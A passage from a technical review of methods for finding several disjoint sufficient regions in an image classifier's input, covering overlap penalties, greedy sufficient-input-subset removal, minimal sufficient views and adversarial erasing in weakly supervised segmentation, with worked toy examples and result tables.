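Much of this difficulty comes from fixing the first mask before looking for the second. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review, distinguishes iterative methods from those that produce all their explanations in a single optimisation. In the toy example, optimising two disjoint masks together would select {a, b} and {c, d}, with a combined score of 1.82, whereas starting with {b, c} and then taking {a, d} gives only 1.25. But a joint search requires choosing the number of masks in advance, and it is harder because all the masks can change during the optimisation.

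Karimzadeh and colleagues optimise several outlines together. They add up the areas of the outlines, so pixels shared by two outlines count twice in the area penalty but appear only once in the classifier's input. This discourages overlap without a Dice term. It fails if two outlines start in exactly the same place, because they then receive identical gradients and never separate. The classifier also receives all the outlined regions at once, so the objective doesn't require each one to be sufficient by itself. In the toy example, one outline could cover b and another c, and the two together would form a single explanation.

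### No test for when to stop

A search for the best mask of a given area always returns a mask, even when the remaining regions contain little or no evidence for the prediction. If every remaining 5% region scored between 0.01 and 0.02, the search would still return one of them, and it would look like any other mask.

The threshold step of the single-mask method could detect this, because it returns no result when none of the four areas up to 20% reaches the required class probability. The published loop doesn't handle that case. It runs for the number of rounds the user chose and adds each mask to the stored set. It would therefore store a failed mask too, and the next round would penalise any mask that overlaps it.

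Ross and colleagues propose stopping when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. They tested their procedure on images of 5 × 5 pixels in which two independent rules separate the classes. One rule was that all four corners have the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. The first two classifiers learned one rule each. The third did no better than guessing, and its explanations were noise. This was a favourable case because the researchers could measure each retrained classifier's accuracy and knew there were only two rules. For masks on a fixed classifier, the stopping rule would have to use the class score of each new mask instead of accuracy.

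In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) prevent each new counterfactual from repeating earlier changes. Each round ends once the counterfactual succeeds, meaning that the classifier's output has crossed a threshold. They request only one or two counterfactuals per image because few distinct ones exist.

Byra and Skibbe's loop could easily include a similar check. After each round, the program could run the classifier on the new mask, measure the overlap with B, and stop if the score is too low or the overlap too high. Evidence could remain even after the loop stops, because the search may have missed a good region or the next sufficient region may need more than 20% of the image.

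### Results over three rounds

Byra and Skibbe ran three rounds on the 752 ImageNet-S50 photographs with ResNet-50. They measured precision, the share of a mask that lies on the labelled object, and the hit rate, the share of masks with precision above 0.5.

| Mask | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Best of the three for each image | 0.73 | 0.77 |

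Later masks lie on the object less often, but some of this decline is unavoidable. If an object fills 10% of a picture and the first mask also covers 10%, a precision of 0.68 means that the mask covers object pixels making up 6.8% of the picture. Only 3.2% is left for a second mask that doesn't overlap the first. If the second mask is the same size, its precision can be at most 0.32, even if the classifier doesn't use the background.

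Byra and Skibbe don't report a random baseline, so it is also unclear how far the third round's precision of 0.30 is from chance. A randomly placed mask has an expected precision equal to the share of the image that the object fills. If the objects filled 30% of the image area on average, random masks would match that precision.

The best-of-three figure uses the highest of three precision values for each image, so it can't be lower than the first value. Choosing the highest value also requires the object's outline. Three masks from independent searches without a penalty would also have a best value above their average.

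The first mask hit in 72% of the images and the best mask in 77%, so in about 5% a later mask hit where the first had missed. The second mask hit in 42%, so in at least 37% of the images both the first and second masks lay mostly on the object. This fits the idea that a classifier can recognise an object by more than one of its parts. In one of Byra and Skibbe's examples, the first three masks mark different parts of an aeroplane.

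These figures don't show that the later masks are sufficient. The comparison doesn't include class scores for the second and third masks, how many reached the threshold, or how much the masks overlapped. Precision could fall this way if the classifier had learned to use backgrounds, or if the later searches had found nothing and returned whatever was left.

### The boat, the water and the sky

Byra and Skibbe generated five masks for a photograph that the classifier labels "boat". Some cover parts of the boat, and others cover the water, the clouds and the blue sky. The fifth covers both sky and water. Byra and Skibbe conclude that the network associates boats with their usual surroundings, and they suggest that it may compare sky and water to reach its decision.

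This classifier could easily have learned the association. It chooses among the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, few of which often appear on open water, so water is a useful clue.

One photograph can't establish this, though. The fill was a blurred copy of the image, so a blurred boat may have remained visible between the sharp sky and the sharp water. The search also found the fifth mask after four others had already covered most of the boat. A mask that covers two areas doesn't show that the network compares them, since either area might be enough alone, or one might contribute nothing. Running the classifier on the sky alone and on the water alone would distinguish these cases. The example is best read as a hypothesis about the classifier, which one could test on many pictures of boats away from water and of water without boats.

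### Different masks from random starts alone

Different random starts can also produce non-overlapping masks without a penalty, as they did in Byra and Skibbe's single-mask search.

Other optimised masks have the same instability. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 deletion method on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and found that changing only the random seed changed the masks. On versions of the two networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels, the masks were 1.22 times as consistent across seeds, so some of the variation depends on the classifier. Averages over a dataset can hide this instability. The average score on a test that adds pixels back varied 74 times as much with the number of optimisation steps as with the seed. A stable average precision therefore doesn't show that the masks for a single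 image agree.

*Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) reports the same problem in a related search for pixels whose blurring raises the score of a chosen class. Repeated runs gave different masks until the method included extra regularisation terms.

Restricting the mask's shape can also reduce the variation between runs. Karimzadeh and colleagues started their single outline from nine points spread across an image, and every run ended on the same object with slightly different edges. The 2019 extremal-perturbation method always starts with the whole image visible, so its results don't vary with the starting mask. The image may still contain more than one sufficient region.

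Each round of Byra and Skibbe's loop trains a new network from new random weights, so the second mask differs from the first because of both the penalty and the new start. Running the same loop without the penalty (λ_d = 0) would separate the two effects. If the resulting masks overlapped almost as little and reached the threshold as often as those trained with the penalty, the penalty would have little effect. Byra and Skibbe trained five networks per image for their single-mask results, which would provide most of the data for this comparison, but they report only the average scores.

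## Removing each region found and searching again

A search can also hide the first region permanently and look for the next one in the rest of the image. Carter and colleagues built such a loop in 2019 and call each region it finds a *sufficient input subset*. The loop treats every pixel as either visible or hidden and needs only the classifier's scores. It works on any input that divides into separate features, so they ran it on beer reviews and DNA sequences as well as handwritten digits. In one review that a network rated highly for aroma, it found three separate groups of words, each enough for that rating.

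### Criteria for the collection

The user sets a threshold τ for the class score in advance (0.7 for the digits). Hidden pixels take their average value over the dataset. Carter and colleagues preferred this to zeros, which affected the predictions more, and to random values, which would make the result vary between runs.

For an image that scores at least τ, they look for disjoint subsets S₁, …, S_K that meet three criteria:

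1. Each subset scores at least τ when everything else is hidden.
2. No smaller part of any subset scores at least τ.
3. The pixels outside all the subsets, taken together, score less than τ.

Because of the third criterion, the subsets together form a necessary region, even if no single one of them is necessary.

Meeting all three exactly would require trying too many pixel combinations to be practical, so the published procedure is greedy. It makes the best single choice at each step and never revises it.

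### Hiding every pixel and bringing the last ones back

The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Start with all available pixels visible. Try hiding each one in turn, and hide for good the one whose absence leaves the highest score. Continue until no pixel is visible, and record the order.
2. Bring pixels back in reverse order, the last one hidden first, until the score reaches τ. The pixels now visible are the new subset.
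3. Delete that subset from the available pixels. If the rest still score at least τ, go back to step 1 with only those. Otherwise stop.

Step 1, called backward selection, starts with the whole image, so features that affect the prediction only in combination are still together when the search evaluates them.

Backward selection also runs the classifier again after every removal, whereas most importance rankings score each feature once. On the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues took as many top words from each of three such rankings as backward selection had kept. Those selections often fell far short of the threshold. When the researchers kept adding words until the selections reached it, the selections were significantly longer than the subsets from backward selection.

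It may seem wasteful to go on hiding pixels after the score has dropped below τ. The reason is that the score can recover. Take three patches p, q and r, a threshold of 0.9, and these scores:

| Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|
| p+q+r | 0.92 |
| p+q | 0.6 |
| p+r, q+r | 0.5 |
| p | 0.92 |
| q, r, or none | 0.3 |

The search first hides r, which lowers the score to 0.6, and then q, which brings it back up to 0.92. In step 2 it finds p alone. A search that stopped at the first drop below 0.9 would have returned all three patches.

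### What the two propositions guarantee

Carter and colleagues prove that hiding any single pixel of a resulting subset brings its score below τ, and that the subset is the smallest sufficient one that backward selection passed through in that round.

The single-pixel claim follows by contradiction. Suppose the search returns S, but hiding some pixel of S would still leave a score of at least τ. From S, backward selection hides the pixel whose absence leaves the highest score, so the next smaller set also scores at least τ. Step 2 checks that smaller set before S and would have stopped there, so it could not have returned S.

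This property, which some later work calls 1-minimality, is weaker than the second criterion. For example, if the score of q+r in the table is raised to 0.7, the search hides p first, and the only sufficient set it passes through is the full set of three. Hiding any one of the three brings the score below 0.9, as the proposition guarantees, but p alone is sufficient.

The second proposition is that the score is below τ once every subset in the collection is hidden, which follows directly from the stopping rule. Carter and colleagues also say that no additional sufficient subset exists outside the collection. That holds for monotonic classifiers, where revealing more of the image never undoes a sufficient region, but it can fail for others. If the leftover patches are u and v, and u scores 0.92 alone but 0.4 together with v, the loop stops without using u. Real networks can behave this way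 too, as in the ladybug photograph example.

An easy remedy is to run steps 1 and 2 once more on the leftover pixels, even though their joint score is too low. In this example, the extra pass would hide v first and find u. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary round, and it can also miss a region because it is still greedy.

The method returns nothing when the fill alone reaches τ. In that case the classifier would make the same decision about an average image, and no part of this image accounts for it.

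### "Or" rules and "and" rules

To show when the method behaves well, Carter and colleagues work through some simple decision rules. In one, the score is the maximum of several part scores:

f(x) = max{g₁(S₁′), …, g_L(S_L′)}

The parts S₁′ to S_L′ are disjoint, and no two have the same score. Each g reaches the threshold on its own part and falls below it if any pixel of that part is missing. This works like a logical "or", as if a classifier could recognize a car from either its wheels or its headlights. The method recovers all L parts, starting with the highest-scoring one.

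An example with two parts shows why. While the wheels are visible, hiding a pixel of the weaker headlights does not lower the maximum, so backward selection removes the headlights and keeps the wheels. After step 3 deletes the wheels, the maximum depends only on the headlights, so the second round finds them.

If the score is the minimum of the part scores instead, it works like an "and". Hiding any pixel of any part brings the score below τ, so the method returns one subset that contains all the parts. A subset made up of a wheel and a headlight could look like two explanations, but neither part is enough without the other. The number of subsets therefore distinguishes the two rules, which a single heat map can't do.

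### One region where two exist

The result for "or" rules requires parts that share no pixels. The four-patch classifier breaks this condition. It accepts {a, b}, {b, c} or {c, d}, and the middle pair overlaps both of the others. With a threshold of 0.9, the first round goes as follows:

| Visible patches | Score after hiding one more | Patch hidden |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a: 0.95, b: 0.91, c: 0.91, d: 0.95 | a |
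| b, c, d | b: 0.91, c: 0.3, d: 0.95 | d |
| b, c | b: 0.3, c: 0.3 | b |
| c | c: 0.3 | c |

Step 2 restores patch c, which scores 0.3, and then patch b, which raises the score to 0.95, so the first region is {b, c}. The remaining patches, a and d, together score 0.3, so the loop stops with one region even though {a, b} and {c, d} are disjoint and both sufficient.

This result meets the method's criteria. The pair {b, c} is sufficient and minimal, and the leftover patches are not sufficient, so no other mask can be added to the collection. The criteria don't require the largest possible collection, which here has two masks.

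The outcome also depends on score differences that don't affect which combinations are sufficient. Suppose the pair {b, c} scored 0.905 instead of 0.95, and each larger combination scored the same as the best pair it contains. The same eight combinations would still pass the threshold of 0.9, but backward selection would end with {a, b} or {c, d}. The other pair would remain, and the loop would report two regions.

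Greedy selection can find fewer regions than possible even when the score is a sum of patch contributions. Carter and colleagues show that their method meets all three criteria exactly for such scores. But suppose five patches contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the decision requires a total of at least 5. The method first takes the patch that contributes 5, then the patches that contribute 4 and 3, and stops because the remaining two add up to only 3. Its second region exceeds the requirement by 2, whereas pairing 4 with 1 and 3 with 2 would have given three regions instead of two.

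So the number of regions that the loop reports is a lower bound on how many disjoint sufficient regions an image has.

Ties are another source of arbitrariness. In the four-patch run, the search could have hidden d before a, or c before b, with the same result. In real networks, the choice can affect which pixels remain. In a follow-up paper, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection hid last in each image of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. For one of their networks, these pixels clustered along the bottom border, which they traced to the way their program broke ties.

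### The cost of going pixel by pixel

For an image with p pixels, the search for the first subset tries p pixels, then p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 classifier runs. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k runs. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels needs 307,720 runs for its first subset. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-50, needs about 1.26 billion. At a thousand runs per second, finding the photograph's first subset takes more than two weeks.

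Carter and colleagues point out that all the trials within one step can run in parallel, which reduces the number of consecutive steps to the order of pk. The total computation stays the same, so running them in parallel helps far more with digits than with photographs.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a general trade-off between speed and quality in searching for minimal subsets after training, and concludes that most scalable methods converge on suboptimal subsets.

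### Removing many pixels per gradient step

The 2020 follow-up introduces Batched Gradient SIS (sufficient input subset). The program computes the gradient of the score with respect to the mask instead of hiding every remaining pixel in turn. This lets it rank all the pixels with a single backward pass through the network. It then hides a batch of the least important ones, computes a new gradient, and continues.

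With g pixels per batch, finding a subset takes on the order of p/g gradient computations. For the 224 × 224 photograph and batches of 100, that is about 500, while the original method needs more than a billion model runs.

The subsets are still certain to be sufficient, but Carter and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that these subsets may be larger than those from the exhaustive search. The proof of 1-minimality requires the program to test every pixel, and here it only estimates their effects. A gradient describes the effect of fading a pixel very slightly, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

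Removing patches in batches can also lead to a larger subset than necessary. Under an "or" rule in which {a, b} and {c, d} score equally well, hiding any one patch leaves the score unchanged. No patch looks more important than another, so the program could remove a and c together in a batch of two. The remaining patches, b and d, are useless together, so a subset built up from them needs at least three patches, whereas the one-at-a-time search would have found a pair.

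In practice the method found small subsets for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, but people could not see anything meaningful in them. Unlike the 2019 method, it also requires access to the network's gradients.

### Removing groups of pixels

Kawano and colleagues, whose search found the six regions in the photograph of the Egyptian cat, use the same loop with coarser steps. They call the regions minimal sufficient views, and retitled their paper *Minimal Sufficient Views* when they revised it in 2025. A region counts as sufficient if the top category stays the same, whatever that category's score.

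To find one region, the program divides the available pixels into β groups, by default using SLIC, a standard method that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It hides each group in turn and removes the one whose absence changes the class score least. Then it divides the remaining region into β new groups and repeats, so the groups get smaller as the region shrinks. The search ends when removing the chosen group would change the top class. As in the 2019 loop, the program then deletes the finished region from the image and starts again, as long as the rest of the image still gives the original class.

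The number of classifier runs depends on β and hardly at all on the number of pixels. If the groups are equal in size, each step takes β runs and removes 1/β of the region. Shrinking the region from the whole image to 5% of its area then takes about 10 steps and 42 runs at β = 4, and about 94 steps and 3,000 runs at β = 32. Doubling β roughly quadruples the number of runs, because each step needs twice as many runs and removes half as much of the region.

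The timings that Kawano and colleagues gave in the 2024 version fit this estimate. They are averages over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-101 on one Nvidia A100 graphics card:

| Groups per split (β) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 0.46 | 1.97 | 8.48 | 41.56 |

Each doubling of β multiplies the time by between 4.3 and 4.9. The factor probably exceeds 4 because finer groups also lead to more regions per image. Processing all 1,000 photographs takes under eight minutes at β = 4 and about eleven and a half hours at β = 32.

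### A weaker kind of minimality

Kawano and colleagues give up minimality at the level of pixels. They require only that removing any one of the β groups change the category, a condition they call β-split-minimality. If β equals the number of pixels in the region, every group is a single pixel and the condition becomes 1-minimality.

Suppose a region has shrunk to 160 pixels, of which the classifier needs only four. At β = 4, each group has about 40 pixels. If each group contains one of the four needed pixels, the search cannot remove any group and stops with 156 unneeded pixels. At β = 16, the needed pixels occupy at most four of the sixteen groups, so the search can always remove another group, and the region can shrink to those four pixels.

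A small β therefore tends to give larger regions. It also gives fewer of them, because unnecessary pixels in the first region are unavailable to later ones. Kawano and colleagues found that the average number of regions per image fell as they lowered β from 32 to 4.

The published algorithm doesn't guarantee even the weaker condition, although the paper states that every region satisfies it. The program checks the predicted category only for the group whose removal changes the score least, in either direction. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives the original category a score of 0.55 on the full image. Removing one group lowers the score to 0.48, which changes the decision, while removing another raises it to 0.80, which doesn't. The program picks the first group because its change is smaller, then stops because the decision changes, even though it could have removed the second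 group. Testing all β groups before stopping would fix this without more classifier runs, because the program has already run the classifier on each of them.

The search also ends at the first failure. Unlike the 2019 procedure, it doesn't look for a smaller sufficient region beyond a temporary drop.

### The way of splitting changes the count

How the program draws the groups matters as much as how many it draws. The four-patch classifier shows this with β = 2, if we let a score of 0.9 decide whether the category stays the same:

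| First split | Regions found |
|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | {a, b} and {c, d} |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | {b, c} |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | the whole image |

With the first split, the program can remove either half and later finds the other half as a second region. This coarse search does better than the patch-by-patch search above, but only by luck. With the last split, removing either group destroys all three working pairs, so the program can't remove either one.

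Kawano and colleagues ran a comparable test on five photographs that ResNet-101 labels "Egyptian cat". Besides SLIC, they used a Voronoi partition, which assigns each pixel to the nearest of a set of points without regard to what the image shows. They counted these regions:

| Way of splitting | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Cat 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC, β = 16 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
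| SLIC, β = 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Voronoi, β = 16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Voronoi, β = 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first cat is the one with six regions, but the same network and photograph give three, six, seven or eight regions depending on settings unrelated to the classifier, so "six" is best read as "several". The order of the photographs is fairly stable, with the first two always at or near the top. Kawano and colleagues conclude that one should treat the regions of any single image with caution, and they use averages over many images to relate the number of regions to accuracy.

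### Searching among internal units

*DD-CAM* (2026) uses delta debugging, a faster way to shrink a set. Programmers use it to cut a long input that crashes a program down to a short one that still does. *DD-CAM* applies it to units inside the network instead of pixels, and finds a set of units that preserves the prediction and from which no single unit can be removed without losing it. Testing the units one by one is enough if they don't interact in the last part of the classifier. Otherwise, the method tests combinations.

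It produces one such set per image. One could delete those units and search again, but the resulting image regions might overlap, because different units can respond to the same pixels.

### How removal compares with an overlap penalty

Removal and Byra and Skibbe's overlap penalty differ in several practical ways:

| | Removal, pixel by pixel | Removal, in groups | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
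| Pixels shared between regions | none | none | some, if the score gains enough |
| When the search ends | the remaining pixels score below τ | the remaining pixels no longer give the category | after the number of rounds the user chose |
| Gradients | only for the batched version | not needed | needed |
| Shape of a region | any scatter of pixels | patches that become finer during the search | smooth |

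Removing each region prevents any overlap, but a pixel-by-pixel search could put every second pixel of an eye into the first subset and the pixels in between into the second, so that both subsets show the same eye at half the resolution. Using smooth masks with a penalty on overlap makes this much less likely, because a smooth mask can't alternate from pixel to pixel. Two smooth masks may share a few pixels at their edges, but this is less of a problem than interleaved subsets for someone who wants to know whether the classifier has a second kind of evidence.

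The classifier also affects how scattered the subsets are. Carter and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits. For the convolutional network, the subsets for the digit 4 were mostly connected pieces of pen stroke, although the method does not favour neighbouring pixels. For a simpler, fully connected network of similar accuracy, the subsets consisted of pixels from all over the digit. Grouping pixels by colour and position makes the regions easier to read for either network, but it also affects the result, as it did with the cats.

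Removal doesn't need gradients, so it can be used on a classifier that someone else runs and that returns only scores. Kawano and colleagues also applied their program to a car detector, counting the decision as preserved when the detection probability was at least 0.25. For one car, the program found three regions, one of which showed the bottom of the car and the road.

The pixel-by-pixel search also returns the same regions every time if the fill and the rule for ties are fixed. Byra and Skibbe's search uses random starts, so its regions can vary between runs.

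The stopping rule is the easiest advantage to transfer to Byra and Skibbe's loop. Before each new round, the loop could hide the regions covered by all the earlier masks and run the classifier once on what remains. If the score is below the threshold, another round is unlikely to find much, though it still could if the classifier isn't monotonic. This check takes far less computation than training another coordinate network. In the boat photograph, it would have shown before the fifth round whether the sky, the water and the parts of the boat outside the earlier masks were still enough for the label "boat".

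## Erasing regions to find whole objects

Researchers in weakly supervised semantic segmentation were already erasing regions and searching again two years before Carter and colleagues published their removal loop. They train programs to outline objects using images labeled only with category names such as "dog" or "train". Hand-drawn outlines would be better training material but take far longer to produce, so researchers often start from an ordinary image classifier and a heat map of the areas that contribute to its score. The map tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, because that part is enough to identify the category.

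Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, enlarged the marked area by erasing each part once they had found it. Their loop resembles removal, except that it retrains the classifier in every round, so the later regions don't necessarily explain the original classifier's prediction.

### How adversarial erasing works

The heat map is a class activation map, which Chen and Sun (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, describe as the basis of most work in the field. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a list of feature values f(u) at each image position u. The classifier averages these lists over all positions and multiplies the result by a list of weights w for the category. Applying the weights at each position instead gives the map:

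A(u) = w · f(u)

The class score is the average of A over all positions, plus a possible constant, so A(u) shows how much position u adds to the score. Setting negative values to zero and dividing the rest by the largest value gives a map from 0 to 1.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the images and their category names.
2. Compute the activation map for each category named for an image, and mark the positions with the highest values (the top 20%).
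3. Fill the marked region with the average pixel value of the training images.
4. Return to step 1 with the erased images, and stop when the classifier no longer learns the categories well.
5. Merge all the regions marked in an image into one.

The merged regions serve as training outlines for a second network, which does the segmentation. The loop never tests whether a region is sufficient or necessary for the prediction.

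### Results after one to four rounds

Wei and colleagues used 10,582 training images from PASCAL VOC 2012. They measured success by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover. If each outline contains 100 pixels and they share 60, the result is 60/140, or 43%. The mean below is taken over the 20 object categories and the background.

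| Rounds merged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's final training loss (approximate) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mean intersection over union (%) | 44.9 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Car | 29.2 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Sheep | 61.4 | 69.7 | 64.5 | 55.9 |
| Chair | 13.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Background | 82.6 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 74.4 |

The training loss measures how badly the classifier fits the category names, so a rise in loss means the remaining image content is less informative. Wei and colleagues took the loss of 0.15 as a sign that no useful regions were left, and kept only the first three rounds.

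The stopping rule is imprecise because the loss rises gradually and the procedure sets no threshold for it. The clearest evidence for stopping at three is the segmentation score, which requires hand-drawn outlines for the validation images.

Using three rounds is also a compromise between object categories. Of the 20 categories, three did best after one round, seven after two, six after three and three after four, while "bottle" did equally well after three and four. Wei and colleagues suggest adapting the number of rounds to each image as future work.

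### A new classifier in every round

Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads. It gives a photograph of a dog a score of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 when the head is hidden. Adversarial erasing trains a second classifier on dog images with the heads erased. The second classifier learns to recognise bodies, gives the photograph a score of 0.90, and has an activation map that marks the body. But the original classifier would still give the body alone a score of about 0.05.

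The second region shows that dogs' bodies contain enough information for a network to learn the category, but not that the original classifier used them. The second network may also have learned from the erased areas. A grey patch in the shape of a dog's head could itself reveal the category, and retraining lets a network pick up such a pattern.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Ordinary Classifier*, Kweon, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tested whether the retraining is needed. They kept one classifier fixed, erased the highlighted area, computed the map again on the erased image, and merged the maps. On the PASCAL VOC training images, intersection over union rose from 47.8% for the first map to 51.3% for the merged one. The fixed classifier could therefore respond to parts of the object that its first map hardly showed. They conclude that the weaker parts are overshadowed by the strong ones, not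 ignored.

This experiment is much closer to a search for secondary evidence than the 2017 loop. Still, better overlap with the object doesn't show that the newly found parts would be enough for the decision. The gain also can't be compared directly with the gain from retraining, because the 2017 figures are for a segmentation network trained on the regions, and the two studies used different classifiers.

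### Over-erasing

After enough rounds of erasing, the marked regions spread into the background, a problem Wei and colleagues call over-erasing. In *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018) give the example of trains, which usually stand on rails. Once the train is erased, a network can still lower its training loss by associating rails with the label "train".

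Retraining makes this hard to avoid. The image keeps its label after the object has been erased, so training rewards the use of any remaining pattern that predicts the label. Kweon and colleagues point out that the new network receives no signal that the earlier one already erased the whole object. A fixed classifier isn't trained on the erased images. If it never learned to use rails, its score falls once the train is erased. If it did learn to use them, a later region on the rails correctly shows what the classifier uses, although it is an error for anyone who wants to outline the train.

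The right number of rounds also depends on the object's size. *Weakly Supervised Polar Low Segmentation in Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery* (Federici, Grahn and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial erasing to radar images of polar lows, which are small, intense storms over cold seas. A few rounds erase a small storm completely but leave parts of a larger one. In one example, a late round marks land instead of the storm.

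Both groups try to keep the search near the object:

- Hou and colleagues divide the first activation map into three zones. They erase positions above 70% of the maximum, treat those below 5% as background, and steer the next search to the zone in between. They also train the network to assign no category to the background zone. This raised the segmentation score from 56.1% to 57.3%.
- Federici and colleagues allow new regions only close to earlier ones, and give later regions less weight when they train the segmentation network. The method did better than ordinary erasing on breast ultrasound images and on photographs of people. The radar images have no reference outlines, so there they could only compare the results by eye.

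Restricting the search to the neighbourhood makes sense for a storm or a tumour, which forms one connected area. In a search for explanations, it would exclude some of the most interesting results, such as the sufficient region on the tennis player's shorts in the "racket" photograph. Giving later regions less weight would also be a mistake, because the second region found for a fixed classifier can be just as sufficient as the first.

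### A localiser and an adversary

Training a new network for every round is slow, so later methods train the competing classifiers together. *Adversarial Complementary Learning* (2018) builds two branches into one network and erases the first branch's region from the features that the second one receives. Stammes, Runia and colleagues (2020), in *Find it if You Can*, use two separate networks with opposing objectives. The localiser classifies the image, and its activation map determines what to erase. The adversary tries to recognise the category in the erased image. The localiser's loss is

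L = L_class + α · L_adv + β · L_area

L_class is the usual classification error, L_adv is the adversary's score for the erased category, and L_area is the average value of the activation map. L_adv makes the map grow until the adversary can no longer recognise the category. L_area stops the map from covering the whole image, which would defeat the adversary trivially.

The erasing step has to be smooth so that gradients can pass from the adversary back to the localiser. Stammes and colleagues turn each map value A into a mask value with the function 1/(1 + e^(−100(A − 0.5))). This is almost a hard cut at 0.5, since a map value of 0.45 becomes 0.007 and one of 0.55 becomes 0.993. Training alternates between the two networks every 200 steps.

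There are no rounds to count any more, but the weight α has a similar effect. These are averages over six runs on PASCAL VOC:

| α | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Mean intersection over union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| 0.01 | 57.8 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.05 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 42.9 |

Recall is the share of the object that the predicted region covers. As α grows, the regions cover more of the object but also more of the rest of the image, and the overall score peaks at an intermediate α. Over-erasing now results from too large a weight instead of too many rounds. When Stammes and colleagues added their scheme to an existing segmentation method, the final score rose from 60.7% to 62.8%. The score for cats rose from 71.7% to 82.1%, but the score for potted plants fell from 37.8% to 15.4%.

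Both networks keep changing throughout training. A 2026 review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, describes erasing as one of several changes to training that make the model itself better at locating objects. The resulting map comes from a localiser trained to produce more spread-out maps, so it can't explain a classifier already in use.

Kweon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the classifier fixed. They train a second network to produce the map, and the classifier scores the image after the mapped region is erased. The loss penalizes a high score for the erased category and low scores for the other categories in the image. If the map for "sofa" leaves part of the sofa visible, the "sofa" score stays too high, at 0.43 in one example. If the map cuts into a dog lying on the sofa, the "dog" score falls. Intersection over union was 56.0% with this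 scheme and 47.1% when the classifier shared its weights with the network producing the map.

This is a deletion search on a fixed classifier, so the map has to damage every region that is sufficient for the prediction. This helps explain why it covers more of the object. But the search produces a single region and doesn't show which parts of it would be enough alone.

### Segmentation in 2025 and 2026

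Adversarial erasing is no longer among the leading methods. The complete 2017 system scored 55.0% on the PASCAL VOC validation images. *ModuSeg* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.3% for its own method and 72.7% to 79.5% for the 2025 and 2026 methods it compares against. *DiCLIP* (2026), which combines a model trained on images and captions with an image generator, reaches 78.8%.

The gains come largely from big pretrained models. In *ModuSeg*, one such model proposes outlines for everything in the picture, and another supplies features for matching each outline to a category. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) adapts the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation program, and reports accuracy that can exceed that of baselines trained on full outlines. SAM learned from more than a billion outlines, according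 to Chen and Sun, so it already contains the knowledge of object boundaries that earlier researchers tried to extract from classifiers. Researchers still use erasing where such models fail. For example, when Federici and colleagues tried SAM on a radar image, it marked scan lines from the satellite and missed the storm.

### What carries over to explanation masks

Removal loops for a fixed classifier already use the score on the remaining image to decide when to stop. This score is the counterpart of the rising training loss, but it is computed separately for each image, so the number of rounds can vary between images, which the 2017 loop didn't allow.

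The scores of the other categories can be a second sign of drift. If hiding a "sofa" mask lowers the score for "dog", the mask probably covers part of the dog. This works for the PASCAL VOC classifiers in these studies because they score each category independently. In an ImageNet classifier, the softmax values add up to 1, so the others rise when the "sofa" value falls. One would have to compare the scores before softmax instead.

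Retraining could also serve as a separate check. If the original classifier scores low on an image with regions erased, but a classifier trained on such images does well on new ones, the rest of the image probably contains information that the original doesn't use. However, unfamiliar holes might also have lowered the original's score, and the retrained classifier might be using the holes themselves to predict the class.

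An explanation should keep the regions separate, because merging them would turn "the head or the body" into one region containing both. Overlap with the object is also an unsuitable measure of success, as the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph showed. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a further problem, using a photograph of a duck as an example. Water may predict the label "duck" better than the duck's feet do, since many duck photographs show water and few show feet. If the head scores 0.9, the water 0.6 and the feet 0.4, any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Even a perfect estimate of these scores therefore can't recover the duck's outline.

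Choe and colleagues also retested several methods for locating objects, giving each the same number of labelled images for tuning. Plain activation maps averaged 63.8% over three datasets and three networks. *Adversarial Complementary Learning* scored 0.9 points lower, and another erasing method 0.1 points lower. Choe and colleagues attribute much of the earlier reported progress to differences in tuning and in the cut-off applied to the maps. The test didn't include the repeated erasing rounds of 2017, but it shows that a wider map can easily be mistaken for a better one.

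## Searching for many regions first and separating them afterwards

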